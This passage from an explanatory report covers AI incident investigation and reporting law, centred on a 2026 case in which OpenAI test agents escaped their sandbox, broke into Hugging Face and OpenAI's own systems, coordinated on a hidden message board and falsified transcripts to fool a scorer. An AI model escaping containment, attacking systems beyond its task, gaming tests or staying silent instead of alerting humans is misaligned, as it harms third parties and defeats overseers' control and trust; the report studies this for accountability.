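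Cryptographic proof could reduce the need for that trust. With a zero-knowledge proof, a company can show that a particular set of weights produced a particular answer, without revealing the weights. The company would first have to publish a commitment, a digital seal that fixes which weights the proof refers to. An investigator could then check whether the model that advised the man was the one the company had tested before release.

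Zero-knowledge proofs are slow. Gao and colleagues cited work from 2022 in which a proof for a single prediction by a small image model took 41 minutes, and judged them too slow for large language models. Researchers are still working on them. In May 2026, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety brought together more than 100 researchers and engineers to discuss how third parties could gather trustworthy evidence without unrestricted access. Besides zero-knowledge proofs, they discussed recomputation, in which a checker reruns some of the work and compares the results, and confidential computing, in which protected hardware can provide evidence of what software it is running. With confidential computing, checkers rely less on the AI company and more on the hardware maker.

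Even a perfect proof could establish which model ran, but not whether its advice was safe or why it gave that advice. For most incidents, on-site access is more useful today. Remote access is better suited to repeated tests, and proofs to disputes about a model's identity. All three depend on the company's cooperation unless a law gives someone the power to demand access, as the EU AI Act does for the AI Office. Companies sometimes cooperate, as when two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, received access after the Hugging Face breach.

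### What companies publish instead

Outsiders without deeper access have to rely on what companies choose to publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, last released in December 2025, scores this on 100 yes-or-no questions. The average for 13 companies was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The table shows the percentage of points that selected companies earned in areas that matter to an outside investigator:

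| Area | IBM | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Average of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of the training data | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Basic facts about the model | 100 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| Risks and risk testing | 100 | 60 | 20 | 60 | 0 | 32 |
| Release and updates | 100 | 75 | 88 | 63 | 50 | 69 |
| Monitoring after release | 100 | 57 | 43 | 71 | 0 | 43 |

The fall from 58 to about 41 probably overstates the change in companies' behaviour. Wan and colleagues replaced or revised all but nine of the questions, made several of them stricter, and added companies they had not scored before. Only seven companies submitted their own reports, compared with 14 a year earlier, and companies that engaged more with the team tended to score higher. Still, some of the decline is real. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 how much computing power it used for training,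 but did not do so in 2025.

Companies publish more about updates than about most other subjects, which should help with silent changes. All 13 have a public change log. But six, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, do not explain how they number and retire versions, so a customer may struggle to tell which version produced an answer. Risk testing is harder to check. Four companies test for risks before release and publish the results at launch, and only IBM releases enough code and prompts for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company discloses how much its training data overlaps with its test questions, so a high score may partly reflect answers the model saw in training.

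The index measures whether a company discloses something, not whether the disclosure is accurate or the model is safe. IBM's score shows that a company can publish far more than its competitors and stay in business. But IBM, like the other two highest-scoring companies, sells mainly to businesses. The man with the chatbot on his phone is more likely to use a model from a company in the middle of the ranking. None of the 13 companies publishes detailed figures on how much people use its main model, so even an investigator who had measured the failure rate precisely could not say how many others had received the same advice.

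## The Hugging Face breach and its outside investigation

Outsiders who can only send questions to a model rarely learn why it failed. In the summer of 2026, three researchers learned much more because OpenAI let them read what its AI agents wrote while breaking into Hugging Face.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran the test without some of its usual safeguards, in an environment meant to keep the agents off the internet. They reached the internet anyway, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though no human had told them to. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets there, obtained credentials for production systems and downloaded four private code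 repositories.

### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face detected the break-in itself, with monitoring software that uses a language model to sort security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack that an autonomous AI system ran from start to finish, and said the company had reported it to law enforcement. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* adds that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible.

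Hugging Face had logged more than 17,000 events from the attack and reconstructed the timeline from them in hours. But it did not know which model had produced them, and its notice allowed for either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an unrestricted open-weight one. The missing evidence was at OpenAI, where nobody yet knew to look for it.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who found out |
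|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training exchange messages and reach the internet without permission | A team inside OpenAI |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, which they allow to continue | OpenAI's on-call responders |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal service | OpenAI's incident responders |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its cybersecurity tests | |
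| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which shuts them out | Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | The public |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data | |
| 19 July | An alert flags unusual activity in OpenAI's own network | OpenAI's security team |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
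| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |

The alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own infrastructure, which agents had by then turned to attacking. OpenAI describes that activity as separate from the chain of events that led to the Hugging Face breach. While dealing with it, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the outside account and the name of an OpenAI server, so they might eventually have traced the attack to OpenAI. However, OpenAI found out when it did because agents had attacked its systems as well.

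Staff had seen parts of the problem weeks earlier. The responders on 27 June worked out that agents were using an internal service to leave each other messages. Yet OpenAI reports that the leaders who handled the outage on 5 July were unaware of this message board and its significance. It concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". This is a small-scale example of scattered incident reporting, since all the reports were inside one company.

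OpenAI's remedy is a single procedure for escalating reports of misbehaviour by models, and software that monitors the models' written reasoning. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If the staff on call for the most serious alerts cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity.

In its public notice of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the breach an "unprecedented cyber incident". The company had already informed Hugging Face and the developer of the software in which its agents had found flaws. It later committed to notifying other services where agents had used exposed credentials. Neither the notice nor its two July updates mentions a report to a regulator. Whether any law required one depends on state and EU rules, which have different thresholds.

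The notice left many people in the industry unsatisfied. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on 24 July that executives were pressing the company for more details, including how the model had rationalised its behaviour. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided reporters' questions the day before, saying that the company was still investigating. Hugging Face could not tell from its logs how the model had reasoned, so only someone with OpenAI's transcripts could answer that question.

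### The terms of the inquiry

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, investigate. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report.

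The team and the company agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them only for testing or intend them for release?
2. What instructions did the agents receive?
3. What were the agents' key actions, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal what they did?
6. Did separate copies of the models work together, and how?
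7. Did the nature of ExploitGym contribute to the misbehaviour?

OpenAI asked for the seventh question, which was reasonable, and METR's answer was largely yes. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs cannot be attacked in the intended way, and an agent with an impossible task has a strong incentive to look for a way to cheat. OpenAI's figures support this. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

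But the agreement excluded the question of how training had shaped the models, so the outside team could show how the test provoked the behaviour but not why these models responded to a hard test by attacking another company. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. The team was not to ask whether the breach was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

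Within those limits, the team had extensive access. It spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and talked at some length with nine of its researchers. OpenAI supplied more than 70,000 messages and files exchanged by agents, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' raw written reasoning, which companies seldom show to outsiders. The team read many of the messages and selected excerpts from many transcripts, and left most of the analysis to AI agents. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the material. OpenAI also increased the team's limit on text-processing speed tenfold between the first and third visits. An outside group would have needed a large budget to do this work without the company's help.

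The team could not search OpenAI's infrastructure itself and had to request data from staff. It also could not run the internal research model that accounted for about 95 percent of the agents in the attack. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the internal model after the breach and told METR that OpenAI's own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it ruled out experiments. The transcripts recorded what the agents did once, but running the model again would have let the team test whether agents with solvable tasks, or with a clearer warning about other people's systems, would still have joined in.

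OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. It limited direct quotations of the models' reasoning to 30, so the published report paraphrases the rest of the more than 100 quotations in METR's private version. As a safeguard, METR negotiated a statement at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. One of the noted omissions concerns how OpenAI trained and used the internal model.

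### What the return visits changed

The original plan was a single two-day visit. OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts it had selected and a partial reconstruction of the message board. The team asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts. Late on the last day, it also received the full board, which had 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. The first draft included a warning that the team could not draw confident conclusions.

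METR then proposed a broader set of data that would show whether it had seen all the relevant activity. It offered to proceed without this data as long as it could describe the limitation. OpenAI chose that option because assembling the data would take a lot of time, but it invited the team back on 5 August to ask questions and continue its analysis.

To measure what was missing, the team used this second visit to draw 100 messages at random from the board and search its transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the team could find the agent behind only three. That sample is too small for a precise estimate, as the result is compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 4 to 48 percent. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages about the attack and matched a quarter of them. After allowing for matches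 that the search had missed, OpenAI put the share at roughly 30 percent.

Without a third visit, the public account of the attack would have been based on less than a third of the agents' activity. The transcripts of that activity were also unrepresentative, because OpenAI had chosen them by searching for signs of particular steps in the intrusion. Agents that planned, helped or held back could easily be missing.

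OpenAI then collected a fuller set, and the team returned on 15 August. This time the company supplied 1,196 transcripts found by a simple search for agents that had used the message board, close to the method METR had suggested. The team repeated its test with 100 messages:

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the likely agent, but not the action | 6 |
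| Found neither | 1 |

With one miss in 100, the true share of messages from agents in the dataset could be as low as about 95 percent, which is close to METR's conclusion of "well over 95%". Many transcripts have gaps, so METR estimates that it saw a little over 90 percent of what the agents did on the board.

The fuller data changed the team's findings and its confidence in them. After the second visit, the team was still unsure how sophisticated the agents' cooperation had been. Once it had nearly all the transcripts, it could match messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and it found that some agents had assigned work to hundreds of others. It also learned that a word that kept appearing in the messages, which it had taken for the name of a project phase, was the name of one of the coordinating agents.

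The third visit also revealed that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 of their own transcripts, about 7 percent of the total. All the cases the team found were small tests and easy to spot, but an earlier scan for deception had missed them. The agents' reasoning suggested that they wanted to fool the test's automatic scorer rather than people. An outside report that ended with the first or second visit would have overstated how reliable the transcripts were.

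### What the team could verify

In its report, METR marks many statements as things OpenAI "stated" or "attested", so readers can distinguish what the team checked from what it accepted.

| Claim | How far the team could check it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used the message board | Verified | The messages themselves, matched to transcripts |
| The transcripts cover most of the activity on the board | Verified | The search for the authors of 100 random messages |
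| Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task | Verified | Explicit statements in their reasoning |
| Some agents falsified parts of their transcripts | Verified | Commands whose recorded results could not be genuine |
| About 700 agents took part in the attack | Partly verified | An AI model's classification of the transcripts |
| Most agents that joined wanted information about the scorer | Partly verified | An AI model's labels for 100 agents, which the team had no time to inspect carefully |
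| Agents rarely tried to deceive people | Partly verified | Scans by an AI model that had itself taken part |
| Agents did not delete or change messages on the board | Partly verified | The team saw only failed attempts, but OpenAI copied the board after agents had gained administrator access |
| OpenAI gave the team unredacted transcripts | Taken on trust | OpenAI's word, though the team saw no sign of redaction |
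| Nothing critical is missing from 26 June to 6 July | Taken on trust | OpenAI's word and one transcript |
| OpenAI never intended to release the internal model | Taken on trust | OpenAI's word |
| Training rewarded similar misbehaviour | Taken on trust | OpenAI's technical report, which the team did not see before publication |
| New monitoring would have caught the agents in time | Taken on trust | OpenAI's technical report |

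Even the verified claims depend partly on OpenAI, because the company supplied both the messages and the transcripts. Comparing them can reveal a transcript missing from one set, but not an event missing from both. The team also had some evidence that agents had communicated through other channels, but it believes these carried a small minority of the relevant messages.

With the transcripts, the team could answer questions that testing through an interface could not have settled. One agent wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it", and carried on. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent soon joined it. The team found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human to the hacking or cheating, but none that did. A model's written reasoning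 may not reflect everything that produced its actions, but hundreds of agents recording similar reasons and then acting on them is much better evidence than a single agent's explanation after the fact.

The inquiry also changed the public explanation of the attack. In July, OpenAI had described models that were "hyperfocused" on finding solutions to the test. METR found that within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the answers. But they believed the scorer would also check whether they had obtained the answers in the permitted way. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have just submitted the answers.

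The evidence on the agents' motives is weaker than the evidence on the sequence of events. An AI model labelled the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, with several labels allowed per agent. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the first for about 60 percent and the second for 30 percent. METR warns that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

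OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) agrees that many agents already had the correct answers, but lists looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident. Readers can see this difference in emphasis because two accounts exist. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's technical report leaves out the prompt its researchers gave the agents. METR fills part of that gap, reporting that the agents were instructed to use only one specified flaw and warned that other approaches would fail.

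### A suspect as analyst

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long, far more than three people could read in six days. So the team used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the commercial model that had taken part in the attack, for most of the analysis. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the team checked what it could by hand.

These agents made mistakes that the team did not notice for some time. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent in the attack used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless-looking description. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst then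 suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the change.

METR found no clear case in which GPT-5.6 Sol lied in its analysis, but it is not confident that it would have caught one. This matters most for the reassuring finding that agents seldom tried to deceive people, which the model would have distorted if it was inclined to excuse or protect other agents. METR raises this possibility itself, and critics of the inquiry think it disqualifies this approach for any future case in which models really are working together against their overseers.

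A model from another developer would have been a useful check, although OpenAI would have had good reason not to send its unpublished transcripts to a competitor. OpenAI could have avoided this problem by running an open-weight model on its own machines. In July, Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to analyse its logs on its own computers after commercial models refused to process them because they contained real attack commands.

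### What OpenAI alone could explain

OpenAI's technical report covers the causes in training that METR could not examine. OpenAI staff used AI monitoring tools to review the written reasoning from past training runs and found that cheating had become more common during the runs that led to the internal model. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored, copied it and was rewarded, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI also found that agents had increasingly learned to probe the systems around them, and that the more serious forms of unauthorised communication had risen sharply.

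This account is plausible, and it deserves some credit because it is not very flattering to OpenAI. But the examples and measurements come from OpenAI, and outsiders don't have the training data to test them. They cannot tell, for instance, whether one training run caused most of the harm or whether models that customers use behave the same way.

The same applies to OpenAI's assurances about the future. The company reports that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. It also reports that, in early experiments, the instructions and software it uses in its products cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI designed the tests behind both results after it knew what had happened, and a monitor that detects this attack may miss a different one.

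### The access METR had asked for

On 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR proposed that AI companies keep systematic records of cases in which agents act against their users' or developers' intentions, and that independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented 44 such incidents in its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied non-public information. Among other things, agents had escaped from test environments, fabricated results or tried to hide what they had done. These incidents predate the Hugging Face breach, but a raw count does not show how often they happen.

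| What METR proposed | What it received at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol for analysis, but no use of the internal model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents worked | Transcripts covering a little over 90 percent of the activity on the message board, and no direct access to infrastructure |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
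| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | None |
| For the most thorough inquiries, experiments that remove parts of the training data to see what changes | None |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site, with writing and revision in between |

The first half of the proposal concerned what the agents did and why, and the inquiry answered much of it. The second half was root-cause analysis, which would trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the company's planned fixes would work. OpenAI's terms excluded all of the second half. METR had allowed for narrower first investigations that would give the public basic facts sooner, and its work at OpenAI is closer to one of those than to the full proposal.

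### Was it independent?

METR and Redwood chose their own methods, asked for data that OpenAI had not planned to share, and published findings that embarrassed the company. But critics argue that no other industry would call such an inquiry independent. OpenAI set the dates, had approval over the questions, and could remove non-public material from the text. It also commented on drafts, and in response METR corrected errors and changed the structure, emphasis and tone. The critics' main concern is that the investigators' access to the next incident depends on OpenAI's goodwill.

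A footnote in METR's report explains that its work relies on good relationships with AI companies, and that the team was aware it risked discouraging them from inviting outsiders again. These considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its substantive conclusions. Its candour helps readers judge the report, but they cannot tell which sentences would otherwise have been different.

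METR said in its public statement, which Forlini quotes, that the exercise "sets an excellent precedent". The strongest support for this view is the data OpenAI shared. OpenAI gave the team more than a thousand transcripts with the models' raw reasoning while its own investigation was still under way, and twice invited the team back when the evidence proved incomplete. No law required this. A company that expects harsh treatment for being this open might prefer to release a statement and not let outside investigators in.

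The inquiry is a much weaker precedent for who decides the terms. Another company could cite it and offer two days on site, a list of agreed questions and no look at training, without inviting anyone back. The critics would prefer something like the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents and publishes its own conclusions, and they want lawmakers to require such access if companies refuse it. Unlike extra data, that would free investigators from having to stay on good terms with the company under investigation.

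The company's control over the terms can leave incidents out of an investigation, as the agreed dates show. OpenAI ended the period on 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place that day, and METR's transcripts support that date. But agents continued to attack OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model, from the same family as OpenAI's next major model, Astra, regained administrator access using material the earlier agents had left behind. METR did not examine that episode, so the public has to rely on OpenAI's account of it.

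## State reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California already had a law requiring AI companies to report certain incidents to the state, but state officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the breach. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws with the same definition of a reportable incident.

### What California requires

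California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes it as the first frontier AI safety law in the United States.

California's SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained or begun to train a general-purpose model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* puts the current number of models above the computing threshold at a handful, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

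Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

| Type | What happens | Harm required |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft or tampering | Someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without permission | Death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophe | A "catastrophic risk" materialises | Death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage |
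| Loss of control | A frontier model escapes control | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception | A frontier model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | None, but the incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to harm on the scale shown in the table. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The deception category excludes evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", so a company can test whether a model will deceive it without having to report every time it does.

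These conditions exclude some alarming events. If thieves copied a company's most capable model, the company would not have to report the theft unless somebody was hurt. The whistleblower part of SB 53 defines this category more broadly to include property damage, but that definition is used only in deciding which employees the law protects.

A developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The state's form is required to ask for only four things: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can report incidents too, but Cal OES is required to review only the developers' reports.

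The reports are exempt from California's public records law. Cal OES and the attorney general may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. From 2027, Cal OES must also send the legislature and the governor a yearly summary of anonymised, combined information. Because the law covers so few companies, the summary may contain almost no information in a year with few reports.

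Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation and apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller developers must report incidents but face no fine under the law if they fail to.

SB 53 also gives the state some information before anything goes wrong. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use of their models. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page offers a confidential channel for these summaries and for incident reports. The companies write the summaries themselves, and the public does not see them.

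### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The original bill had a different trigger, a "safety incident", which its text on the New York State Senate's website defined as one of several kinds of event, including autonomous behaviour by a frontier model, that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's law. The compromise kept some of New York's provisions but adopted much of California's text.

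Illinois followed when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*), five days before the attack on Hugging Face began. The table compares the three laws. For New York, it uses the final text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). For Illinois, it uses the version of SB 315 that passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

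| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Same definition | Same definition |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe it did | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred |
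| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | Same | Same |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| First yearly summary | 2027 | 2028 | By January 2029 |

In early December 2026, only California's law was in force.

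Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, as Wilson Sonsini points out. Each year, a large developer must give an auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, though it may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. It must then publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. This gives an outsider a legal right to see the company's materials, which METR lacked at OpenAI. The audit covers the developer's framework and transparency duties, including its plans for handling incidents, but not its duty to report incidents, which is in a different part of the law.

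### The breach under California's definition

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (July 2026), Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena tested the Hugging Face breach against the definition. They found that three of the four categories did not apply because each requires a kind of actual harm that nobody had suffered.

The loss-of-control category comes closest to describing what happened, but it requires death or bodily injury. The theft category has the same requirement, and there is no public evidence that the agents took a frontier model's weights, although they did download private code. The catastrophe category lists unsupervised cyberattacks and evading a developer's control, and the agents did both, but the damage was far below the $1 billion threshold.

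That leaves deception, where the breach would have to meet every condition:

| Condition | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques against its developer | Agents falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts | They seem to have wanted to fool the test's automatic scorer, not people |
| It did so to subvert controls or monitoring | Agents got around the limits on internet access and took control of an internal service | They exploited software flaws, which need not involve deceiving anyone |
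| This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour | The test measured attacks on specified programs, not deception of OpenAI | The agents were taking a hacking test with some safeguards switched off |
| It demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk | The models attacked an outside company without instructions to do so | Nobody was injured, and the known financial harm was limited |

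In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In August, METR published its discovery of the falsified transcripts, which makes the deception condition easier to satisfy. The scorer was part of OpenAI's own test, so fooling it could count as deceiving OpenAI. But it is harder to show that these small falsifications were a way of subverting OpenAI's controls.

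Arnold and Llerena consider the condition about catastrophic risk the most difficult, because a limited break-in falls far short of mass injury. Most improvements in a model's abilities also increase the potential for harm, and SB 53 does not specify how much of an increase is "material". The contrary reading is that the breach showed a listed danger actually occurring. Fortune (2026) gives this reading some support, reporting that less than a month after the breach became public, OpenAI announced that its upcoming Astra model had reached a threshold at which it might carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. The announcement is most relevant to the separate attack of 19 July on OpenAI's network, which involved a model from the same family.

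California's officials took the narrower view. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson later said that SB 53 does not require AI companies to tell the state about all their cybersecurity incidents. Neither said which condition the breach failed to meet, but the most likely reason is that it caused no injury or large-scale damage. Snow spoke 16 days before METR and OpenAI published their detailed findings, so he may not have known about the falsified transcripts.

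A company cannot avoid reporting a serious incident just because it happened during a test. The law's exclusion for evaluations covers only deception in tests designed to elicit it. Mission Local describes the reporting duty more narrowly, as limited to incidents outside an evaluation.

Cal OES's conclusion is probably the better reading of the law, but even in December, the office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, considered it unclear whether the breach was reportable. The developer has the transcripts that would settle whether a model deceived it, and it is also the first to decide whether the definition applies. If it decides that no report is due, the state may never learn that there was an incident to consider.

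### One incident, four offices

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, a frontier developer learns that an agent running on its model has taken over the controls of a water plant and injured two workers. Because this loss of control caused bodily injury, it is a reportable incident in all three states if their laws cover the developer's models. Crowell & Moring considers such coverage likely for any major developer, because the laws apply to companies whose models people in those states can use.

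| Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 March, 9 a.m. | An appropriate authority, if people are still in imminent danger |
| Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. | New York's new office, Illinois's emergency management agency and Illinois's attorney general |
| Tuesday 16 March | Cal OES |

The reporting periods may also start at different times. In New York and Illinois, the period starts when the company has grounds to reasonably believe an incident occurred. In California, it starts when the company "discovers" the incident, a term SB 53 does not define. A company that suspected on 1 March that its agent had caused an incident, but confirmed this on 10 March, might argue that its California report was not due until 25 March.

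The shared definition greatly reduces the work of reporting to four offices, because the company has to decide only once whether the event is a critical safety incident and can send nearly the same short description to each office. A federal rule could reduce the work further, because each law lets a company comply by following a federal standard that the state has accepted as at least roughly as strict as its own. Companies would still have to send New York a copy of each federal report, under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). Illinois will accept a federal standard only if it also requires independent audits.

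But because the definition is shared, all four offices could fail to hear about another group of agents breaking into a company if the agents injured no one and did not clearly deceive their developer. New York's original trigger might have covered such a case, since it depended on evidence of increased risk and did not always require deception or injury.

New York may be able to close part of the gap without a new law, because its office can consider additional reporting requirements that serve safety and transparency. Companies might challenge a rule that went well beyond the statute's definition. California's annual statutory review is narrower, because the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer" but not "critical safety incident."

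### OpenAI's request and the state's lawsuit

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. The company wants the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the first major AI lab to ask for changes.

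OpenAI wants developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. It would define these as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. SB 53 already covers some incidents involving unreleased models, so the proposal would mainly add a duty to monitor and a reporting trigger that doesn't require injury or deception.

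This definition would fit the Hugging Face breach well, and the word "could" might also cover failed attempts. But it would not cover agents that took over only their own developer's systems, as OpenAI's agents did on 5 July and 19 July, because no third party was involved. OpenAI did ask for stronger protections against models that get around internal security controls, but a duty to protect those systems would not by itself require a developer to report when the protection fails.

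California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had announced an investigation into the breach by early September and sued OpenAI in November. He alleges that the company's lack of safeguards led to the hack, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). If the case reaches discovery, the state could obtain records that a report to Cal OES would never have included, but the state can bring such a case only once it knows enough to sue.

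Bonta can also enforce SB 53 without a reportable incident, because a large developer violates the law if it fails to follow its own framework. In February, Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog group's allegation that OpenAI had failed to follow its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed the claim, and Bonta's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Bauer-Kahan told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Confidentiality makes compliance hard for outsiders to judge, since they cannot tell whether a lack of published incidents means that none occurred, none qualified or companies failed to report them.

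On 10 November the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify*, a long guide to putting such laws into practice. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims. They want California to ensure that companies report enough information about serious incidents, and to expand the pool of experts who can evaluate models. They also identify choices the state must make early, such as which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how to triage information about incidents. Triage will matter more if the state requires companies to report more kinds of incidents, because staff will have to separate an urgent loss of control from a routine security failure.

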